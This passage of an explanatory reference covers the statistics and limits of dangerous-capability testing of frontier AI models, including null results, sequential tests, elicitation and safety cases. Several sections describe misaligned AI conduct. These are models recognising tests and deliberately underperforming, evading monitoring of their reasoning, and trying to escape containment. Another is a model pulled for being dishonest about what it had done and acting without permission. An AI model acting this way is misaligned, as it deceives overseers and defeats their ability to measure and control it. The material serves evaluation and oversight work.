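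The first participant is right that the trade-off is unavoidable. Any policy that releases some models accepts some chance of a miss, and refusing to state how much weight a miss gets leaves that judgment hidden. He also expected that properly set standards would look too cautious to most people, which could make them hard to adopt. The example supports him, because with *L* at 50 and an alarm at three successes, 64% of alarms would be false, and a developer that looked only at its alarms might conclude that the test was broken.

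The objection about unforeseen failures is also sound, and its effect can be large. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the test is blind to the real danger, so that a dangerous model performs no better on it than an acceptable one. With *L* at 50, the best cut-off is still three successes, but the miss rate rises from 4% to 8% and the expected loss from 0.39 to 0.58. Extra runs could not bring the loss below 0.25, because they don't help if the test is blind. Evaluators should include the chance of blindness in the calculation, but they have little basis for choosing 5% over 1% or 20%. For the worst harms, where *L* is very large, that guess could matter more than the test results.

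### Who sets the loss ratio

A developer bears much of the cost of a false alarm, through lost sales and delays, while the public bears most of the cost of a miss. Suppose a miss costs society fifty times as much as a false alarm, but the developer would bear only a tenth of that cost. From the developer's position *L* is 5, and its best cut-off in the example is four successes. For society it is three. The developer's choice raises the miss rate from 4% to 12% and society's expected loss from 0.39 to 0.67, even if the developer applies the rule perfectly. (Customers also suffer from false alarms, so the gap may be smaller in practice.)

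Jackson and colleagues describe risks from AI-enabled cyberattacks as largely involuntary, because the people exposed to them do not control them. Public opinion can eventually force companies to raise their standards, but it may lag well behind the technology. They therefore think that society should decide how much risk is intolerable, and that statistics can inform that decision but not settle it.

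That is a good reason for a public body to set the loss ratio, or at least a minimum for each kind of harm. Anterola and colleagues note that California's law penalizes a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but not for falling short of a standard that applies to everyone. A developer can therefore comply while using a loss ratio that serves its own interests. A regulator might err in the other direction, since people are more likely to blame it for an attack than for research that a needless restriction prevented. Publishing the ratio would at least let defenders, patients and competitors challenge it before the next model is tested.

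## The case against relying on test results to show safety

A published loss ratio is of little use if the test doesn't respond to the danger. People who hold the fourth view think evaluators can rarely be sure that it does, so the case for a model's safety should rest mainly on other evidence. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed what would have to be true for a model's failure on a test to show that it is safe. They set out the wider argument a month later in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024).

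Critics accept that a model's success on a task proves it can do at least that much. But a failure doesn't put an upper bound on its capability, because better tools or further training might have produced a success. Critics also argue that tests can't reliably forecast what future models will do, or robustly assess a misaligned model, meaning one that acts on its own towards goals its developers did not intend. They think more thorough testing won't remove these limits as long as evaluators measure capability only by watching what a model does.

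### What a failed test has to assume

A developer that infers safety from a model's failure on dangerous-capability tests assumes that its threat models are complete. They are incomplete if an attacker, or the model itself, can find a way to do harm that nobody considered. For example, Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that people miss.

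The developer also assumes that a model must be able to do the stand-in task before it can do the harm. This assumption is wrong if there is another way to cause the harm. Evaluators who know an attack well may be able to rule out other methods for human attackers, but a model acting alone might use a method that no person would and that doesn't require the skill they tested.

Finally, the developer assumes that its tests adequately elicit the model's capabilities. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write outside its allotted memory, on the benchmark CyberSecEval 2. About two months later, Google's Project Naptime gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its own tests had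 omitted basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low (Anthropic, 2026).

The amount of elicitation needed depends on the threat. To assess misuse, evaluators only have to get more out of the model than attackers could. They can do this if they have a version without safety training and can fine-tune it, while attackers have only a monitored service. If someone steals or publishes the model's files, attackers can fine-tune it too, and a government's experts might do it better than the evaluators. To assess the risk from a model acting on its own, evaluators would have to find nearly everything it can do, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that they have.

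Forecasts require more assumptions. Developers look for precursors, which are milder abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and leave a safety buffer between the two. But the milder and dangerous abilities might appear together if they have a common cause, or the gap between them might be shorter than the time between tests. Anthropic had planned a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale, but found that its techniques could not confidently predict such a buffer, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

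The argument is strongest for models near a threshold. If a model fails easy versions of every task, even with capable people trying to help it, it probably can't do the hard versions. Barnett and Thiergart claim only that a failure is not strong evidence on its own. They also concede that elicitation may become easier as developers train models for long tasks, though they consider this very uncertain.

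### Models that recognise tests

A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) listed sandbagging as a research category, meaning an ability that could pose severe risks but did not yet meet the company's criteria for regular tracking. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) warned that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing", and gave this as a reason the company could not guarantee meeting its own standard against sabotage by models.

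By November 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6 Astra already recognised tests often, sometimes without saying so in its written reasoning. Scores on some biology tests fell slightly, and he raises the possibility of sandbagging, but says he does so more because of a general worry about sandbagging than because of the scores.

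A model can recognise a test without underperforming in it, and a small fall in scores can have other causes. GPT-6.2 Astra did well enough for OpenAI to rate it Critical in cybersecurity, so it was not hiding everything it could do. Recognition is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour, because a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested will pass them. To mislead a capability test, it must also deliberately underperform.

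Tests can miss problems even when the model is not deceptive. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

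Running a test more times reduces errors due to chance, but not errors due to deliberate failure. Suppose one in ten dangerous models deliberately fails every run, the rest succeed in 20% of runs, and a single success is enough to flag a model as dangerous. Ten runs would then miss about 20% of dangerous models, 30 runs would miss 10.1%, and 300 runs would miss 10.0% (calculated for this reference). The longest test uses ten times as many runs as the 30-run test but still misses the models that deliberately fail.

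Fine-tuning can sometimes expose models that deliberately underperform on tests. A model trained on examples of successful work may stop holding back, but evaluators have no such examples for a kind of attack that nobody has discovered. Evaluators can also use a honeypot, which is a staged situation where the model could do harm and appears to be unobserved. A model that does harm there has shown that it is misaligned, but declining doesn't prove that a model is safe, because it may have recognised the trap.

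### When to assume the capability is present

More test runs may not be worth buying if some dangerous models perform exactly like acceptable ones on the test. Consider the earlier example, in which a miss causes a loss of 50 units, filtering an acceptable model causes a loss of 1 unit, and filters prevent 80% of the harm from a dangerous model. If the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the developer should leave the filters off only after a result at least 4.4 times as probable from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one. If more than 22.5% of dangerous models perform exactly like acceptable ones, no result can reach that ratio, however many runs the developer makes. If a miss causes a loss of 500 units, the limit falls from 22.5% to about 2% (both limits were calculated for this reference).

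A developer that thinks the share is above the limit should add the filters whatever the test shows, and spend the money it would have used to rule out danger on making the filters work. It might still test whether the model can succeed, because a success could justify something more burdensome, such as a pause. Nobody knows the true share, but for the worst harms a developer would need to be very confident in its test before relying on a model's failure to show that the model is safe.

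Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. A developer of a high-risk system would have to halt if the experts did not think the assumptions very probably held. They also recommend outside audits with the same access as the developer's staff, stronger security, and continuous monitoring for misalignment. They admit that these measures are inadequate because nobody understands AI systems well enough to guarantee their safety.

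### From test results to safety cases

The companies have partly moved in this direction, mainly by adopting ideas from the safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as a way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Barnett and Thiergart's objection still applies if a safety case argues that a model is safe because it failed dangerous-capability tests, since that argument needs the same assumptions. A safety case based on safeguards, however, can succeed even if the model has the capability.

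In October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. It thought fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. By February 2026, it was finding this argument hard to make for automated AI research. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said ruling it out required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required this only after a model crossed the threshold.

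Version 3.0 of the policy, adopted later that month, extends this approach. For the risk that a model gives people with basic training help with weapons, Anthropic commits to keeping its existing protections. It recommends that every frontier developer argue that neither users nor anyone who steals its model could do much more harm with it. For sabotage, a developer can at first argue mainly that its model lacks the ability. As that becomes harder to show, the developer will probably need to add monitoring, limits on the model's access, and evidence that the model doesn't tend to deceive. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, Anthropic wants developers to consider that those systems may have manipulated the evidence.

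Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers capabilities, threats and safeguards together, estimates the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that could dramatically accelerate research and the public version omits important information.

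These arguments can use more evidence than a fixed test, but it is harder for outsiders to tell when a company has failed to make such an argument. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises delays only in certain situations, such as when it has a significant lead or all its closest competitors have strong safety measures. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the change broke promises people had relied on. Anthropic's reason was that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. This reason concerns competition more than the limits of testing, and a company could accept everything Barnett and Thiergart say about tests and still promise to pause.

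In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under them, developers should track how often models recognise tests, set levels that block further progress, and keep records that a model can't alter. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers should each be able to veto a run, which should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

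The September guidelines did not cover deployment. By November, OpenAI was using safety cases and required a safety review before moving a model from research to internal use or from internal use to public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During training, when OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) points out that they do not get the employee-level access that Altman had promised. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass people, the first of which would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

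### Why capability tests still matter

Safeguards need testing too, and those tests have some of the same weaknesses. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape their isolation and reach the internet. If they fail, the containment may be sound, or the models may have missed a route or held back. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. Some safeguards are easier to check than a model's hidden abilities. For example, a developer can send a filter thousands of requests known to be harmful and count how many get through. Developers can also use several layers of safeguards so that one failure need not be disastrous, though a capable model might defeat more than one.

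Developers also need to know roughly what a model can do to decide how strong its safeguards should be. If they assume every model is highly dangerous, they will spend a great deal on safeguards for models that aren't. A small developer might be unable to afford precautions like those OpenAI took with Astra, and needs some way to show that its model is too weak to require them.

Barnett and Thiergart's own rule could be even more burdensome. They say developers can't currently justify several of the assumptions, especially for models acting alone, so a regulator that applied the rule strictly would probably have to halt frontier development. Some people would welcome a halt, but it is a much larger step than asking developers to publish their assumptions.

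Imperfect tests still catch problems. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on behavioural tests. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. A developer that had stopped testing because models can recognise tests might have released it.

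When tests catch one problem, we still don't know how many others they miss. If a developer keeps retraining a model until it passes, the model may have learned to recognise the tests. The developer should therefore keep some tests out of the retraining process and use them only for the final check.

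## How many runs a negative result needs

A developer that has reserved some tests for a final check still has to decide how many runs to make. A dangerous model can fail every run by chance, even if it doesn't recognise the test and isn't deliberately underperforming. This is more likely when there are few runs or when even a dangerous model rarely succeeds. Evaluators can calculate the probability before they start.

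### What zero successes rule out

If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of independent runs, it fails all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%. A model with a higher success rate would succeed at least once in more than 95% of tests of *n* runs. Solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

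Ten failures in a row therefore leave a bound of 26%, and 30 leave a bound of 9.5%. GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts, a rate below 26%, so ten failures by another model would not show that it is weaker. For longer tests, Kaur gives bounds of 0.57% after 520 failures and 0.14% after 2,100. Developers could publish such a bound with every null result without running more trials, but they rarely publish even the counts. In nine of their public reports, Kaur found only one harm rate given with the exact numbers of harmful outputs and trials.

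The same reasoning works when the model succeeds occasionally. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi assume that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold, and let evaluators claim absence only if the results contradict that assumption. With a threshold of 1% and a 5% chance of error, evaluators could claim absence after 299 runs with no successes, 473 runs with one, or 628 runs with two (calculated for this reference). Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings had too few runs to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

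### When a null result justifies release

An upper bound says nothing about how often an acceptable model would also fail every run, and a release decision depends on the comparison. Kaur therefore calculates a likelihood ratio. Let *p* be the success rate of a dangerous model and *r* the acceptable rate as a share of *p*, so that an acceptable model succeeds in a fraction *rp* of runs. The likelihood ratio of a null result is then

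[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]ⁿ.

When *p* is small, the logarithm of this expression is about −*np*(1 − *r*). Let *t* be the likelihood ratio that the developer requires, which the loss ratio and the prior odds determine. A null result is strong enough to justify release if

*n* ≥ −ln *t* / (*p*(1 − *r*)).

Kaur's regulator, with a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, needs *t* = 0.01. If an acceptable model succeeds half as often as a dangerous one (*r* = 0.5), that takes 915 runs at a dangerous rate of 1%. At lower rates the number grows almost in proportion, as Kaur's figures show:

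| What a null result should achieve | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as probable from an acceptable model | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Ten times as probable | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| A hundred times as probable | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| Fewer than 5% of dangerous models produce one | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |

Pilditch (2026) notes in *Knowing When to Stop* that a single task in some AI agent benchmarks uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. Even at $100 a run, 92,097 runs would cost about $9.2 million.

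Kaur states two theorems about this limit for evaluators who can do at most *N* runs. If a dangerous model succeeds at a rate above −ln *t* / (*N*(1 − *r*)), some number of runs within that maximum is enough for a null result to meet the required standard. If it succeeds at a lower rate, no test within the maximum can produce such a result, however varied its prompts. With 100,000 runs and *t* = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.009%. Counting successes doesn't help below this threshold either, because zero successes is already the most reassuring outcome a test can have.

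Both theorems assume that the runs are approximately independent, that every run has the same chance of success, and that the scoring rule is fixed. Changing the scoring rule can move a capability across the line. For example, if evaluators also count partial successes, a dangerous model may score on 1% of runs instead of 0.01%. Kaur doesn't claim that the mathematics is new, since the underlying bound dates from 1983. Kaur also doesn't say that any particular weapons capability falls below the line, because nobody knows the real rates.

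### How current benchmarks compare

Kaur audited eight public test suites, most of which check whether a model will respond to harmful requests. Seven of the eight are long enough that fewer than 5% of models with a 1% harm rate would produce a null result, but none is long enough to meet that standard at a harm rate of 0.1%. At that lower rate, 59% of models would produce a null result on AdvBench (520 prompts), 73% on StrongREJECT (313 prompts), and 12% even on the largest suite (2,100 items).

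Comparing two models' harm rates takes more prompts than putting a bound on one model's rate. Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model has halved the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur estimates that AdvBench would detect the improvement 23% of the time and HarmBench, with 400 prompts, 19%. Evaluators would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to detect it 80% of the time.

These figures depend only on the size of each suite and on assumed harm rates, so they don't rank the suites by quality. Two of the suites don't measure harmful output. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur includes both because people cite them in support of the same kind of claim. The prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench differ markedly from ordinary users' requests, and no public collection of real attacks is large enough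 to show whether the prompts resemble them.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the strength of a null result if one occurs, but not how often an acceptable model will produce one. With *p* at 1%, *r* at 0.5 and 915 runs, an acceptable model succeeds in 0.5% of runs. It fails all 915 with probability 0.995⁹¹⁵, or about 1%. A developer that released only after a null result would therefore flag 99% of its acceptable models. (This and the remaining figures under this heading are calculations for this reference, except where they come from Kaur.)

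Such a test is almost no better than flagging every model without testing. With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, flagging every model has an expected loss of 0.5 false alarms. The 915-run test has practically the same expected loss, because the formula gives the number of runs at which releasing a model after a null result has the same expected loss as flagging it.

How serious this is depends on how often acceptable models succeed. In each row below, *p* is 1% and a null result is a hundred times as probable from an acceptable model:

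| Acceptable success rate | Runs needed | Acceptable models that fail every run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (*r* = 0.5) | 915 | 1% |
| 0.1% (*r* = 0.1) | 509 | 60% |
| 0.01% (*r* = 0.01) | 463 | 95% |

Requiring zero successes therefore makes sense for a task at which acceptable models almost never succeed. If they sometimes do, evaluators should count successes and flag the model if the total reaches a cut-off. When a dangerous model succeeds in 1% of runs and an acceptable one in 0.5%, they need about 3,100 runs and a cut-off of 23 successes. This keeps the chances of missing the dangerous model and of flagging the acceptable one to about 5% each. If the acceptable rate is 0.1%, 628 runs and a cut-off of three are enough.

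The common convention of holding both error rates to 5% doesn't suit a regulator with a loss ratio of 100. If a model is equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable, missing 5% of dangerous models creates an average loss of 2.5 false alarms per model evaluated, five times the loss from flagging every model without testing. With the same 3,100 runs, this regulator should set the alarm at 16 successes, which would miss about 0.1% of dangerous models and flag about half of the acceptable ones. Reducing false alarms to about 4% while keeping misses at 0.1% would take roughly 7,000 runs.

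Counting successes also lets evaluators recognise when a success suggests that a model is acceptable. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts in which a dangerous model succeeds on 1% of prompts and an acceptable model on 0.5%. The dangerous model would succeed about five times on average, so exactly one success is about seven times as probable from the acceptable model. When both rates are ten times lower, neither one success nor none is strong evidence, because one success is only 1.5 times as probable from the dangerous model and none is only 1.3 times as probable from the acceptable one.

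### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Evaluators can save runs by checking the results as they come in. The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for quality control in manufacturing. After each run, evaluators divide the probability of getting the results so far from a dangerous model by the probability of getting them from an acceptable one. They stop when this ratio reaches an upper or lower boundary. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) reproduces the formula for setting the boundaries from the error rates evaluators will accept. If both error rates may be 5%, evaluators stop once the results are 19 times as probable from one kind of model as from the other.

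In the invented example in which acceptable models succeed in 5% of runs and dangerous ones in 20%, this leads to a simple rule (calculated for this reference):

| Successes so far | Pass the model after | Raise the alarm if this happens within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 runs | – |
| 1 | 27 runs | – |
| 2 | 36 runs | – |
| 3 | 45 runs | 10 runs |
| 4 | 54 runs | 19 runs |
| 5 | 63 runs | 28 runs |

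A fixed-length test needs 50 runs, with the alarm at six successes, to keep both error rates below 5%. The sequential test meets the same limits with an average of about 31 runs for an acceptable model and 23 for a dangerous one. (The usual approximations give 46 runs for the fixed test and 28 and 19 for the sequential one, all slightly too low.) For an acceptable model, the sequential test uses about 39% fewer runs, in line with the average reduction of up to 40% that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report when the capability is absent.

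The saving isn't guaranteed for any one model. About one acceptable model in eight would need more than 50 runs. A model that succeeds 10% of the time, midway between clearly acceptable and clearly dangerous, would need nearly 50 on average. Evaluators who book computing time in advance have to allow for these longer tests.

The number of runs also depends heavily on the success rate that evaluators call dangerous, which is the test's second hypothesis. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which examines the same test for validating assisted and automated driving, objects that the choice of this hypothesis is arbitrary but greatly affects the amount of testing. In the example, lowering the dangerous rate from 20% to 10% would raise the average number of runs for an acceptable model about fivefold, to around 160.

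Stopping early is safe only under a rule designed for it. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out that anyone who can keep checking an ordinary p-value for as long as they like will eventually get a significant result, even if there is nothing to find. They use a measure that works like a gambler's winnings. The auditor starts with one unit of money and bets on finding a type of input on which the system performs badly. If there is no such type, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. This holds no matter when the auditor stops, even if each result influences what they test next.

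Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could use the same approach to let experts follow up promising attempts while still controlling the rate of false alarms. Zhou and colleagues reached a conclusion after about 20 observations in some of their experiments. They caution that passing such an audit shows only that this auditor's strategy did not find a failure. A pass supports a general claim about the system only if the strategy would eventually find any failure that exists, and they warn against making that claim when the auditor is weak.

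Other stopping rules are meant to produce a precise estimate rather than a decision. Pilditch, of the UK AI Security Institute, built a tool that stops testing when the estimated success rate is precise enough, by default when its 97% interval is less than five percentage points wide. In nine trials of about 2,000 planned runs each, it would have cut the number of runs by 57% to 97% with little change in the scores. The reduction was larger for graded scores than for pass-or-fail ones, because each graded run provides more information.

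When a model rarely succeeds, the interval quickly narrows to five points, which is still far too wide to distinguish 1% from 0.5%. The tool has a safeguard that treats the interval as five times as wide when the estimated success rate is very low. The nine trials never triggered it because their lowest success rate was about 5%, so Pilditch tested it on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the tool stopped after 120 runs and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, the tool continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8%.

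The error here was an overestimate, but early stopping could also miss a capability, because a model with a success rate of 0.65% would fail 120 runs in a row about 46% of the time (calculated for this reference). The safeguard's default threshold may also be too low. The experiment applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%, but by default it applies only below 1%, so an estimate of 2.7% would not trigger it.

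### Better procedures and positive controls

A procedure that usually succeeds against dangerous models and usually fails against acceptable ones can replace thousands of runs. In Kaur's red-team example, campaigns succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failed campaign is nine times as likely if the model is acceptable. If a dangerous model instead responds harmfully to 0.1% of a fixed list of prompts, and an acceptable one to half as many, evaluators would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to get evidence that strong. Three failed campaigns would exceed the ratio of 100 that the regulator needs.

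A campaign counts as one run, however many prompts it contains. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, has run the procedure once. To get a second independent run, evaluators must start again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting each prompt separately.

To learn how often a procedure works on dangerous models, evaluators need a positive control, a model known to have the capability. If the procedure can't elicit the capability from that model, its failure on a new model is very weak evidence that the new model is safe. Kaur says that developers routinely build such controls but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

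The positive control also needs enough runs. If a procedure succeeds in nine of ten campaigns against it, the 95% lower bound on the procedure's true success rate is only 61%. At that rate, a failed campaign is 2.3 times as probable from an acceptable model as from an unacceptable one, compared with nine times at a 90% success rate. The regulator would then need six failed campaigns instead of three (calculated for this reference).

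The rate for acceptable models is harder to measure. If evaluators can only say that it is below some figure, they should use that figure, which understates the strength of a null result. Using a positive control that tries its best overstates that strength if the tested model deliberately fails.

### Runs that tend to fail together

Evaluators often run each task several times, but a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so repeated runs add less information than independent ones. The effective number of runs is the total divided by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With 25 runs per task and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 runs give about as much information as 294 independent runs.

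Measured correlations can be much higher. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) mostly ran each question 64 times on two benchmarks that require tools or research across several documents. They found correlations from about 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest was for GPT-4o on the hardest questions of one benchmark, where it succeeded 6.6% of the time. GPT-5 succeeded on 44% of the same questions, with a correlation of 0.63. Correlations may differ in tests for dangerous capabilities, but evaluators need some reason to assume a correlation of zero.

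Correlation between runs of the same task can severely weaken a null result. Suppose evaluators make their roughly 915 runs as ten runs at each of 92 tasks, with a correlation of 0.30. The design effect is 3.7, which leaves about 250 effective runs. Kaur warns that the design effect is only a rough guide for null results and recommends modelling the variation between tasks directly. When we did this for this reference, we found that the null result was about seven times as probable from an acceptable model as from an unacceptable one, while the regulator needed it to be a hundred times as probable.

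The obvious remedy is to spread the runs over more tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with 400 runs in total, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% smaller than ten tasks with 40 runs each. They assume more variation between tasks than they measured, but even at a correlation of 0.30 the reduction is 61% (calculated for this reference). Once evaluators run out of tasks, they can only repeat the ones they have. Repeating is also right when the threat depends on one particular task, because evaluators then want the success rate on that task rather than on a whole class of tasks.

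Published results often leave it unclear what was counted. In 2023 Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal to four of 328 prompts. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. The share of harmful responses matters most to users, since responses are what they receive, but readers can't calculate it from the report.

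### Testing many capabilities at once

The more capabilities evaluators test, the more chances they have to make an error. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive versions of this and of the less strict Simes method for several capabilities. The hypothesis that evaluators try to disprove determines which error a correction controls. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi try to disprove that the capability is present, so their correction reduces misses, in which evaluators wrongly conclude that it is absent. If evaluators instead try to disprove that the model is acceptable, the same correction reduces false alarms and makes misses more common.

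A developer making a single release decision may not need to adjust the miss rate for the number of tests. If it releases the model only when all ten tests are negative, and each test misses a dangerous capability at most 5% of the time, a model with a dangerous capability passes all ten at most 5% of the time. But false alarms accumulate, and ten independent tests like the 50-run example, each with a 3.8% false-alarm rate, would flag 32% of acceptable models at least once. Raising the alarm threshold from six successes to eight cuts this to 3%, but each test then misses 19% of dangerous models instead of 5% (calculated for this reference).

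A developer needs to correct for misses when it makes a separate claim about each capability, for example to decide which safeguards to leave off. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) covers the general problem, for categories such as mutations or species that a sample may miss. For *M* categories and an error rate α, the corrected rule of three is ln(*M*/α)/*n*. With 520 runs for each of ten capabilities, the correction raises the bound on every capability that never appeared from 0.58% to about 1.02%.

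Colombi and colleagues warn that correcting only for the capabilities that never appeared gives a bound that fails more often than it should. If a model succeeded at seven of the ten tasks, correcting for the three null results would lower the bound to 0.79%. But all ten capabilities had a chance to produce a misleading null result, and the developer would be counting only those three. Colombi and colleagues offer tighter bounds that use the full set of results and remain valid, but a developer with only ten capabilities to report can simply correct for all ten.

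## How hard to push the model and what to count as success

All of these calculations start from a success rate, which evaluators can raise a great deal through better elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power.

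Evaluators who get less out of a model than attackers would will miss dangerous models, and evaluators who get more than any real attacker could will raise false alarms. In the invented example, suppose attackers can get an acceptable model to succeed in 5% of runs and a dangerous one in 20%. Evaluators make 30 runs and raise the alarm at four successes. The table shows what happens if their own elicitation halves or doubles both rates (calculated for this reference, like the other figures for invented examples in this section):

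| Evaluators' success rates, compared with attackers' | Acceptable model succeeds | Dangerous model succeeds | Dangerous model missed | Acceptable model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.5% | 10% | 65% | 0.6% |
| Equal | 5% | 20% | 12% | 6% |
| Double | 10% | 40% | under 0.1% | 35% |

The weak test has few false alarms only because it rarely raises any alarm. The strong test catches nearly every dangerous model but flags over a third of the acceptable ones. Evaluators who know they have got more out of the model than attackers would can correct for this by raising the cut-off. With both rates doubled and the alarm set at seven successes, they would miss under 2% of dangerous models and flag under 3% of acceptable ones, both lower than with the matched test. Pushing hard is therefore harmful mainly when evaluators use a cut-off chosen for weaker elicitation. In practice, though, nobody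 knows by what factor the evaluators' success rates exceed the attackers', and it probably differs from model to model.

### Which attacker to match

AISI points out that attackers vary in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can pay for. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for results on a large compute budget, which indicate what a well-resourced group could do, and on a small one, which indicate how accessible the ability is to everyone else.

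There is also a case for pushing the model somewhat harder than today's attackers can, because the users of a widely available model will try far more approaches than any evaluation team. In the elicitation guidelines accompanying its example protocol, METR (2024) aims for the capabilities that a plausible amount of further work would bring out.

Telling a model whether its answers are correct is more realistic in some dangerous-capability tests than in others. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, with this feedback in one condition and without it in another. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, repeated submission raised scores by 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 without it. The feedback is fairly realistic in a cyber test, because a hacker usually learns at once whether a break-in has worked. Someone planning a biological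 weapon would need laboratory work to find out, so a biology test that gave the model instant feedback would overstate the danger.

### AISI's protocol for elicitation

AISI wrote its protocol because elicitation is "part science, part craft", and its teams could not easily reuse one another's results. The protocol is a checklist. Before the main experiment, researchers establish a baseline so they can tell what a new prompt adds, choose the type of analysis, and run a small pilot. They then find and fix egregious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through prompting techniques that might help, such as step-by-step reasoning. They report what failed as well as what worked, so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the craft as evolving norms.

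According to the checklist, tuning can also spoil a result if information about the test tasks leaks into it, or if the tuning tasks differ too much from the test tasks. The standard defence is to report results only from tasks that nobody looked at during tuning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which points to AISI's protocol for more detail, suggests using 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and setting aside another two to five for evaluators to read closely and experiment on by hand. Evaluators can also use this small set to check that the model performs about as well as its developer reports, since a badly configured copy can score too low.

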